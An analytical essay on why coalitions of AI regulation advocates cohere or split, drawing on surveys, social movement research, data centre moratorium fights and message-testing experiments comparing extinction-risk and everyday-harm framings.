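Across countries, the left and right don't seem to divide consistently over AI regulation. In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they report strong support for regulation in all seven countries. Neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted support, but people who thought AI was risky were more supportive.

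The researchers also showed each person pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. The proposals varied randomly and independently in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. People on the left and right preferred the same features.

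This is good evidence that wanting AI regulated isn't naturally a left-wing position. It is weaker evidence about any one country, because Lundgren and Tallberg combined data from all seven countries when they compared left and right, so opposite patterns in two countries could cancel out. Ideology is also not the same as party loyalty, and in China no opposition party competes for power.

Americans as a whole had no clear preference between national and international rules, but that average can mislead. The Fox News poll was also split nearly evenly, with most Democrats leaning one way and most Republicans the other. Across the seven countries, support for international rules was stronger among people willing to give up some national sovereignty to solve global problems. A treaty to slow AI might therefore meet opposition from nationalists in several countries, even where left and right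 agree that AI needs regulation.

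## Why coalitions split

People on the left and right who want the same AI rules may fail to campaign together. Sociologists have studied this problem in movements for clean food, workers' rights, disarmament and many other causes. In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) review the research and find that a shared threat is one of the strongest reasons for organisations to join forces. In Cleveland, for example, efforts to close abortion clinics united feminist chapters that class differences had kept apart.

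A threat may not be enough to unite groups that don't know one another. When day-care workers in Berlin went on strike, feminist organisations never joined them, partly because there was no one with ties to both groups to make the workers' case. Researchers call people with such ties brokers or bridge builders. Past collaborations and the connections of five activists explain which organisations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the American war in Iraq.

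Allies also have to trust one another's promises. *Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006) compared successful and failed attempts to build alliances for the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. Common interests were necessary but not sufficient. Each organisation also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and its partners had to make believable commitments to deliver their share and settle conflicts. Coalitions need rules to settle these conflicts. Kretschmer cites research on the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed nuclear power and fell apart because its decentralised structure couldn't manage internal disagreements.

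How much allies must agree on depends on how closely they work together. In the late nineteenth century, American groups campaigned against adulterated food for different reasons. Farmers feared big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food led to drinking, and a consumers' league thought women had a duty to protect their households. This range of reasons helped to widen the coalition. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that loose alliances can manage with little shared belief, while organisations that meet often and plan events together need more. The Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) similarly recommends single-issue "coalitions of convenience" for quick mobilisation rather than for long-term coordination.

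This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's decision not to ask allies for wider agreement. But a treaty banning superintelligence would take years to negotiate and enforce, so their coalition would have to last much longer than most loose alliances.

Alliances can break up when the threat recedes, the money runs out or a neglected disagreement becomes important. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, once worked with other feminist organisations against domestic violence. After the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central issue, the group struggled to find partners. A military crisis with China could also divide Sanders and Bannon, who already disagree about how to deal with Beijing.

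Unequal resources also strain coalitions. The Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main demand, for indigenous rights and autonomy, and stressed environmental damage to win support from groups such as Greenpeace. Leicht fears that AI safety advocates would similarly play down their main demand to keep larger allies.

### Cause, remedy and message

In a 1993 study of nuclear disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, the sociologist Robert Benford found three kinds of dispute, which *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) describes. Activists disagreed about what was wrong and who was to blame, about what to do, and about how to present the issue so that the most people would act. Peace groups variously blamed the nuclear danger on moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the United States or the Soviet Union.

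These disputes were common and shaped relations between the groups. Benford concluded that the disputes both hurt and helped the movement. A study of one city can't show how often the harm outweighs the benefit, but his categories help explain which disputes would threaten which kind of AI coalition.

A coalition with a single demand can survive arguments about what is wrong, but arguments about the remedy are more dangerous because the remedy is all its members share. A populist alliance can tolerate several remedies, such as taxes and moratoriums, but its members must agree that the companies are to blame.

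Leicht's narrow organisations would face these disputes too. In *AI Factions*, Gage describes a child safety coalition whose members agree that companies should be accountable but disagree on how. Encode, which Leicht holds up as a model, wants companies to check users' ages and to have a legal duty of care towards children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups say age checks would put an ID checkpoint on the internet. One of those groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology, joined the conservative group Americans for Prosperity in signing a letter against age checks.

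Campaigners can sometimes use evidence such as polls to settle a dispute about their message, though not a dispute about whether, for example, capitalism caused the arms race. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter, describes a California ballot measure that combined a freeze on nuclear weapons with moving money from weapons to "human needs". When polls showed that it would fail, the organisers rewrote it to cover only nuclear weapons, and it passed.

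### AI ethics against AI safety

AI ethics and AI safety advocates disagree mainly about what is wrong with AI. Arnold and Toner (2024) describe the dispute in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, published in the online magazine Lawfare. Some AI ethics advocates call fears of extinction "end-of-days hype", or a trick by technology companies to distract people from the harm their products already do. Many AI safety advocates ignore that harm or treat it as trivial compared with extinction. Political differences add to the hostility. AI ethics advocates share the left's concerns about labour, race and the environment, while many AI safety advocates are closer to technology-minded libertarians or national security hawks.

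*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a more careful argument on each side. The "distraction argument" against AI safety is that money, talent and attention are limited, so devoting them to speculative disasters delays justice for people AI is harming now. The "scoping argument" against AI ethics is that an engineer can't tell from calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model.

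The distraction argument is strongest when the two sides compete for the same grant or committee hearing. It is weaker if fear of extinction attracts donors and politicians who would otherwise have ignored AI. Both probably happen, so each side can find examples to support its view.

Some of the charges are more personal. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, and argued that these ideologies have roots in eugenics. Gage says the fight over this left "open wounds". The two sides can't settle an accusation like that by compromise, as they could a dispute over how to divide a research budget.

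Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are. From 102,329 papers at major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out authors with only one paper. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with the roughly 50% expected if two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random. A few people provided most of the links between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to almost 91%.

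The separation is real, but it is not necessarily the result of a quarrel. Researchers usually write with people in their own speciality, and the study's definition of safety includes technical work on robustness by people who may not fear extinction at all. The result shows how much the two fields depend on a few brokers. Roytburg and Miller propose shared research programmes and conferences, which could create more brokers.

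Arnold and Toner, who both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tried to reconcile the two sides through policy. They warned that the feud was clearing the field for industry lobbyists, and pointed to a venture capitalist's manifesto that listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as the enemy. They suggested measures that each side could support for its own reasons:

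- more AI expertise in government
- better ways to measure what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are
- independent audits
- a public system for tracking AI incidents
- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management
- clear legal liability for harm

These measures would help a regulator deal with a biased hiring tool or a model that escapes control. None of them limits how powerful a system a company may build, so they give people who want to slow AI only part of what they want. The two sides could also disagree about how to carry out the measures. For example, an auditor with a month to examine a model has to divide that time between testing for discrimination and testing for dangerous abilities.

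By late 2026 the two sides were cooperating more, though they had not settled the argument. Meredith Whittaker had signed a declaration that included a ban on superintelligence, and Rumman Chowdhury had joined Nate Soares in signing the November statement against Anthropic. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* praises the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, although Sanders fears extinction and the institute's Heidy Khlaaf thinks Anthropic worries too much about future catastrophe.

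This cooperation depends largely on having the companies as a common opponent, and some people would demand a large concession from AI safety advocates in return. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders urge organisers to dismiss both OpenAI's and Anthropic's ideas of safety as marketing. They want campaigns to focus on wealth and power and to avoid "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence". AI safety advocates could join such a campaign only by keeping quiet about their main concern.

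### When should a data centre moratorium end?

Opponents of data centres are less united than they look. Spotlight PA (2026) describes the opposition to some 1,500 planned data centres as a series of distinct fights, since people in Virginia and California may object for different reasons. Opponents can all support a moratorium, but they are likely to disagree about the conditions for lifting it.

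Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium the only leverage people have to force democratic control over AI, not a goal in itself. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would similarly halt construction until Congress passes a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people" (quoted in Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*). But a moratorium works as leverage only if campaigners will give it up in return for something. A family worried about its well gains little from a national AI law if construction then resumes next door. An AI safety advocate would be just as disappointed by a law that protected workers and water but put no limit on training.

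Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, welcome the local campaigns but worry that they draw attention away from the companies' growing power. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* makes almost the opposite complaint. Its writer, who lives in rural North Carolina, supports a moratorium but thinks the bill relies too heavily on arguments about redistribution, job losses and climate justice. Local opponents, who include Republicans, talk about water, land, electricity and who gets to decide. The Republicans among them might come to see the moratorium as "someone else's cause".

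The bill had found little Republican support in Congress, although Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, backed a moratorium in her own state. That is consistent with the writer's fear, but many Republicans would oppose a national halt however it was worded, because they worry about China. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the same moratorium to two groups of Republicans, one with the bill's arguments and the other with the local arguments.

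Unions disagree about whether to have a moratorium. Construction unions want the jobs, while unions of teachers and university professors fund Guardrails Alliance. Actors and screenwriters are fighting separately over the use of their work to train AI. According to Gage, the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not brought these unions to a single position. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that public opposition puts construction unions in a good position to bargain with AI companies for safety measures, job protection and a share of the profits. Such a bargain would not stop the data centres, so it would suit people who want leverage better than people who want to keep a data centre out of their town.

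### Anthropic and the water dispute

People disagree about Anthropic partly because they disagree about what to blame. Those who think careless developers are the problem can treat Anthropic as an ally, while those who blame the AI race see it as another competitor. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complained to Transformer that some AI safety advocates still divide the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", even though all the companies are in the same race.

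Van Dyke and Amos note that a rich partner may try to control a coalition, and that even an unfounded suspicion of this can cause conflict. Advocates who disagree about Anthropic can support the same bill, but they will find it harder to work together in an organisation that the company funds.

Allies also disagree about facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation. He said the two sides struggle to agree on data centres' water use, for example. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks many technical and policy specialists underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects.

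Correcting an ally in public can look like contempt and gives opponents something to quote. Saying nothing is also risky, because opponents can use one false claim to discredit the whole alliance, and AI safety advocates depend more than most on a reputation for expertise. Advocates also need to be sure that the ally is wrong, since a data centre that uses a tiny share of a state's water might still strain one town's supply.

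A broker whom both sides trust could raise the error in private. If that failed, AI safety advocates could still support the moratorium and leave the claim out of their own material. This would be easier in a loose alliance than in one that publishes joint leaflets.

### What happened to the antiwar movement

In *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas followed the American antiwar movement from 2007 to 2009, using 5,398 surveys of people at protests, interviews with leaders and their own observations. Many Democrats had protested because they disliked the Republicans, and they stayed away once their own party won power, although the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued. Broad coalitions weakened, and smaller, more radical ones took their place.

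Democrats' share of protesters fell from 37% in January 2009, the month Barack Obama took office, to a low of 19% that November. If the number of other protesters stayed the same, about 60% of the Democrats must have stopped coming. If other protesters were also leaving, the share of Democrats who left was larger.

Heaney and Rojas see party loyalty as only one cause. ZNetwork's *It's the blind partisanship* quotes them as saying that activists were also short of money, tired of travelling and frustrated by their lack of success. But those problems affected everyone, and Democrats still behaved differently from other protesters.

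Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement* reviews their later book, which describes the elections of a Democratic Congress in 2006 and a Democratic president in 2008 as serious blows to the movement. The 2006 election is the closer parallel to November 2026, when, according to Gage, Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats under a Republican president. The book gives three reasons for the movement's decline, which apply to AI to different degrees.

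Supporters in 2006 and 2008 thought Democrats in power would complete the work. Donors who helped defeat industry-backed candidates in 2026 could make the same mistake before Congress has passed anything.

Many antiwar leaders were Democrats who didn't want to fight their own party. Tomorrow Together, one of the populist super PACs, is partly led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. If a Democratic committee chair proposed a weak AI law, the group would have to decide whether to attack a politician on its own side.

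The antiwar movement also had very little money. This reason for splitting applies least to AI, because committees that favour regulation spent tens of millions of dollars in 2026, though much of that money came from Anthropic.

The comparison fails in other ways. Many antiwar protesters blamed the Republicans, so a Democratic victory seemed to remove the problem. AI companies didn't lose power in November, and people fighting a data centre can still see it going up. Many local opponents are Republicans, and a Democratic victory gives them no reason to stop protesting. Trump also remains president, so Democrats still have an opponent to organise against. If a Democrat takes office in January 2029, the risk that Democrats will leave the coalition will be much greater. Organisers could prepare by asking people at hearings and protests which party they support, then tracking whether Democrats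 stop coming.

Working with a party may still help campaigners. The book compares the antiwar movement with the Tea Party and with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protests against inequality. The Tea Party was closest to a party and had the most success, while Occupy was the most distant. Three movements are too few to prove a rule, and rich donors liked the Tea Party's demand for low taxes, an advantage that critics of AI companies lack. The Tea Party also needed to win over only one party, whereas a treaty on AI would need senators from both.

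### Insiders and outsiders at Copenhagen

Climate campaigners were already divided when governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Hadden's *Networks in Contention* describes a lobbying network of 700 organisations in more than 90 countries that based its demands on climate science. A rival coalition, Climate Justice Now!, drew on the global justice movement and its experience of disrupting summits. The two rarely communicated or planned together. *The fracturing of the climate network* (Busby 2015) notes that a few organisations, such as Friends of the Earth, had ties to both but lacked the interest or ability to act as brokers.

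Hadden mapped the ties between organisations and combined statistical analysis with interviews and observation. Groups with more ties in 2008 to organisations already using protest and direct action were more likely to use those tactics in 2009, even after she allowed for other explanations. Allies shared information and resources and persuaded one another that a tactic was useful or right. AI groups may change in the same way. An evaluator who meets only company staff and an activist who meets only other activists will probably disagree more over time, whatever each believed at first.

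The split hurt the coalition in Copenhagen. As protests grew and the talks faltered, the United Nations secretariat banned almost all observers for the last three days. The ban shut out the lobbyists, who had spent years earning their access, along with the protesters.

A united movement might not have achieved much more. Busby points out that the financial crisis and a new American administration had made a binding treaty unrealistic months earlier. He also thinks the looser system of national pledges from Copenhagen was an improvement, because the United States and China could join it. The exclusion did not last, either. In Duck of Minerva's *What Role for Non-State Actors in the New Climate Governance?*, Hadden describes a warm reception for outside groups at the 2015 Paris conference.

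### When separate groups help one another

Organisations can divide the work without falling out. Van Dyke and Amos cite a comparison of 14 protest events, which drew more people when one organisation led the planning and others concentrated on turnout. In the American movement against the death penalty, lawyers try to save their clients one at a time, while abolitionists want to end executions altogether. The two groups differ in their methods and proposed solutions, but each recognises that it needs the other.

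Even open conflict can be useful. *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015), a study of the Texas women's movement, found that conflict between groups helped activists win an equal rights amendment. An alliance's collapse may also do less damage than its members expect. *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (Heaney and Rojas, 2008) found that when an antiwar coalition broke up, ties between the former partners weakened, but organisations outside the dispute could act as brokers.

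A split is more harmful when groups need the same thing from the same people. A lawyer who stops one execution takes nothing away from the campaign for abolition. But if one AI group asks a senator to pass a bill and another asks the senator to kill it, at least one of them will lose, and an undecided senator has an excuse to do nothing. That could easily happen with a bill like Lori Trahan's original proposal, which offered safety rules in return for overriding state laws.

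Evaluators and campaigners have mostly avoided this problem so far. METR looks for faults in the companies' systems, and campaigners can use what it finds to argue for a pause. But if METR ever reports that a much more powerful model is safe enough to release, campaigners for a ban would have to accept the finding or attack the evaluators whose work they had been quoting.

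## Broad and focused messages compared

Groups that press the same senators also compete for the same voters' attention, so each campaign must decide what to tell them first. A focused message is that companies are trying to build something they can't control, and that it could kill everyone. A broad message starts with jobs, children, electricity bills or corporate power, and may never mention that danger. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, favours a broad message. In the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, she says AI has to resonate as something "affecting people's material lives, not as this abstract tech thing".

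Some AI ethics advocates say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, while some AI safety advocates fear that people who hear only about chatbots and job losses will never learn why anyone wants to stop superintelligence.

### Four things a message can change

Advocates often say that a message "works" without saying what it does. It could raise any of these:

- Agreement: how many people accept a claim, such as that AI is dangerous.
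- Salience: how much the issue matters to them compared with others.
- Willingness to act: whether they will sign a petition, give money or phone a legislator.
- Support for a particular rule: whether they want the law that the campaign is asking for.

Suppose a campaign wants a law that requires independent testers to examine the most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release and lets a regulator block any model that fails. It runs an advertisement about a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. More viewers now agree that AI is dangerous, and they care more about it when they vote. Thousands of them phone their legislators, who respond by banning companion chatbots for under-18s. Most callers are satisfied, because the advertisement never mentioned testing. Support for the testing law may not have changed, and could even fall if people think the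 ban has solved the problem.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends that campaigners lead with everyday harms, but acknowledges that public pressure could stop at age limits for chatbots. To prevent this, it says, campaigners must present each harm as a sign that AI as a whole needs governing. In the example, the advertisement would have to explain that nobody knew how the chatbot would treat a distressed teenager because nobody had to test it, and that the same is true of its more dangerous abilities.

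Experiments on other subjects show that a message can affect one of these outcomes without affecting the others. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a test of 11 ways to change people's beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policy, and their willingness to share information and to act. To measure willingness to act, the test let people proofread sets of numbers to earn donations for planting trees. Gloomy facts made social media users 12% more likely to share information, but none of the 11 approaches got people to do more proofreading.

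In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

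The researchers compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between opinion and action. Still, a campaign shouldn't assume that its most convincing leaflet will also bring the most people to a protest.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

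One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone similar across groups. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how serious it would be.

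Reading about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Change after reading about existential risk |
|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5), February | +0.18 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5), June | +0.12 |
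| Seriousness (1–10), May | −0.42 |
| Seriousness (1–10), June | +0.11 |
| Likelihood (1–10), May | +0.36 |
| Likelihood (1–10), June | +0.07 |

Only the first of these changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in a larger sample in June. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones throughout.

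This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. However, the subjects read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage, and they were not the people who decide which AI harms get money and hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

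The argument about institutions has weaknesses too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes a version in which talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment, which draws attention away from the harm AI is doing. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment needn't mean less attention to harm. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves. Researchers could test whether warnings shift attention by counting the hearings and grants that went to each kind of risk before and after a major warning.

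### The test that populists need

AI populists have the opposite problem, because their strategy fails if hearing about jobs and children makes people less concerned about catastrophe, or no more willing to support limits on the most powerful models. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could be used to test the first possibility, because one group read only about immediate dangers. Their article charts how that group rated existential risks but doesn't estimate the effect. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate it.

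A finding of no effect would show that populists are doing no harm, but their strategy also has to help. John Sherman, the YouTuber who fears extinction, wants to bring people to that issue by "side roads", which works only if a message about children makes them more receptive to a later one about extinction. To test this, researchers could show one group a message about children, another a message about extinction, a third the two in that order and a fourth neither. A month later they would ask everyone about the same law on testing powerful models. If the third group supported the law more than the second, the message about children would have helped.

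Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial in June that covers part of this question. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make workers more productive, or an unrelated idea from economics, and then ask them about regulating AI and redistributing income. The registration lists no results. When they appear, they should show whether worry about jobs raises support for AI rules in general or mainly for redistribution.

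### Which harms move people

When Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. An American survey from 2023, quoted in *Effective AI Outreach*, found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Both surveys are old by the standards of this debate. They measure salience and don't test any message, so they don't show whether people had rejected the argument about extinction or had hardly heard it.

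In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. AI as a problem in its own right ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Trippenbach and Scala, who both work for Seismic, then tested messages with colleagues from two other organisations. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they questioned 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked which would most and which would least motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

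Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mental health and inequality did worse, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method only ranks messages against one another. It can't show whether even the top-ranked message would persuade more people to sign anything, because every participant saw messages and there was no control group for comparison. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could lower the theme's average. This happened to the mental health theme, which included the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

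Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor result on extinction. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but as the researchers concede, nobody has directly shown that they explain reactions to AI. Nuclear war is a difficult case for the theory because the 1983 television film *The Day After* changed opinion about it. The researchers reply that audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. If that is right, a serious AI accident might make the focused message much more effective.

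Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults in 2026. The lab reports in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that the argument about environmental damage was the most effective at making people willing to act, and the one about extinction was the least. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores rank the arguments but don't measure how many extra people each one made willing to act. Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety.

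The lab has some stake in this result. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund as one of the lab's recent donors. The fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI, and the lab urges other donors to do the same in its article. Random assignment protects against some kinds of bias, but the researchers still choose and write the arguments, so a repeat by people with no stake in the answer would be valuable.

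Extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, but the results differ on which message should replace it. Jobs came first in Seismic's test, which had no environmental theme, but did much worse in the British trial. Seismic's focus groups suggest a possible reason. People care deeply about their jobs, but they often see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connect the problem to politics. With a data centre, by contrast, they can attend a planning meeting.

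People are also poor judges of which messages will move them to act. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, a researcher recalls that people said they would respond to gentle, polite climate messages. But when the team tested messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better. This is a bigger problem for Seismic's test, which asked people what would make them act, than for the British trial, which also offered participants a real petition that more than a quarter of them signed.

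A short message may also fail to convey an argument that takes time to explain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes one way to study longer messages. Researchers asked the audience at a Harvard book talk in March how they saw the risk, before and after the event. If researchers repeated this with people chosen at random, and gave some of them a talk on another subject, they could learn whether a full explanation persuades people who wouldn't have chosen to hear one. Even if it does, explaining the argument at such length would be practical only for a campaign that needs to persuade a few hundred legislators, not one that needs millions of voters.

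### Joining climate policy to jobs and housing

A bundled platform goes further than a broad message because it changes what the law would do. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) tested the idea behind the Green New Deal, which proposed combining climate policy with reforms to wages, housing and health care. In June and July 2019, they showed 2,476 Americans pairs of hypothetical climate packages and asked which they preferred.

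A computer put each package together at random from six features: an economic programme, a social programme, a carbon tax, the rise in household energy bills, the cost to the government and the parties of the sponsors. Each person judged three pairs. As in Lundgren and Tallberg's study of AI rules, the choices showed how much each addition changed the chance that people picked a package:

| Addition | Overall effect, in percentage points | Effect among Republicans |
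|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear change |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | +10 | No clear change |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Fell |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Fell |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear change |

Democrats liked most of these additions, and the gains were especially large among people of colour. But raising household energy bills by $55 a month instead of $10 made people 21 points less likely to choose a package, more than enough to cancel the gain from any single addition.

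The experiment measured which of two packages people preferred, not whether they supported either one. In a group of 100 people, 55 might back a climate law and 45 oppose it, whether or not it also paid for housing. If 61 preferred the housing version, including some opponents who would at least get cheaper homes, that version would win the comparison by 61 to 39 but still have only 55 supporters, the same as the plain law.

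Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, report a 2021 survey of 2,521 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, who rated their support for four climate policies. One group saw the policies alone, and four others saw each policy with something added. No addition raised support. Economic redistribution and infrastructure made no significant difference. Social justice measures lowered support among conservatives without raising it among liberals, and a pause on new environmental regulations lowered support among liberals without raising it among conservatives.

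That last result should worry anyone who hopes to hold the left and right together by giving each something it wants, because the additions attracted nobody new and drove away people who disliked them. A coalition with a single demand avoids this risk. The result on social justice is also in tension with advice on how to talk about AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends concrete examples of harm to marginalised communities, so that people come to see AI rules as a matter of social justice. That may win over liberals, but conservatives could conclude that the rules aren't for them. The effect might be smaller here, since describing a law in those terms is milder than adding a clause to it.

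Neither climate experiment applies fully to AI. Many of the additions Bergquist and colleagues tested would give people something, such as a job or a cheaper home, while a platform against AI companies consists mostly of restrictions. Proposals to share AI profits are closer to the climate packages, but are also the most likely to revive old party disputes. Most Americans in 2019 already knew which party favoured climate policy. Fewer have a settled idea of which party favours limits on AI, so a left-wing addition could do more damage by leading Republicans to see the law as Democratic.

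The result on energy bills probably carries over best. If opponents persuade people that slower AI will cost them money, perhaps through their retirement savings, that belief could outweigh anything popular in the package. A coalition could test this by asking separate groups of voters whether they support a limit on training alone, the limit plus a law on children's chatbots, and the limit plus a tax on AI profits, each with and without a stated cost. It should ask about both approval and preference, and report the results by party.

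### What each camp can claim, and the argument from honesty

Populists can fairly claim that everyday harms motivate more people than extinction does, at least in short messages, but not yet that those people will go on to support limits on dangerous models. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply to AI ethics advocates that warning the public about extinction doesn't make it care less about bias or misinformation. These experiments also don't show that another message would win more support for a ban, though Yudkowsky and Soares have little evidence that their own message will mobilize many people.

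Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement focused narrowly on AI safety would struggle, but they still want a public movement built around other harms. Leicht could reply that the people such a movement attracts may ask for the wrong law. Advocates who work with developers could make much the same argument. However, these experiments don't show that politicians would pass the right law if the public stayed quiet.

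Another argument is that advocates who mainly fear AI will kill everyone should say so, whichever message tests best. They are asking strangers to give up time, money and perhaps a technology they enjoy, and those strangers need to know the real reason to decide whether that is worthwhile. The real reason is also needed to justify extreme measures such as a treaty with China, which would make little sense as a way to keep chatbots out of schools. People who discover the real reason later may feel used, which would support accusations of astroturfing.

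Advocates can be honest without mentioning extinction first, or every time. A campaigner who cares about both children and extinction can talk to parents about children without deceiving anyone. Campaigners risk being dishonest when they choose a cause they hardly care about because it polls well, or when they would be embarrassed if the audience learned why they were there. Sherman mostly avoids this problem, since he tells anyone who asks that extinction is his main fear. The problem does apply to a group with a neutral name that runs advertisements about electricity bills, paid for by donors who care only about superintelligence.

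The practical part of this argument can be tested. Researchers could show two groups the same advertisement about children and chatbots, and tell one group that the sponsor is mainly worried about human extinction. If that group trusted the message less or refused to sign the petition, campaigners would know how much support they could lose when a journalist revealed the sponsor's main concern. If the disclosure made no difference, they would have no reason to hide that concern.

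## Whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones

Campaigners can't control everyone who shares their cause. A group that blocks roads or damages property may change what the public thinks of groups that only lobby and hold rallies, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Haines, who coined the term in 1984, studied American civil rights organisations and found that white donors gave more to moderate black groups once more radical ones had appeared. But it's hard to tell from such histories whether radical groups caused the moderates' gains, because a group may also turn to radical tactics after a moderate rival has started to win.

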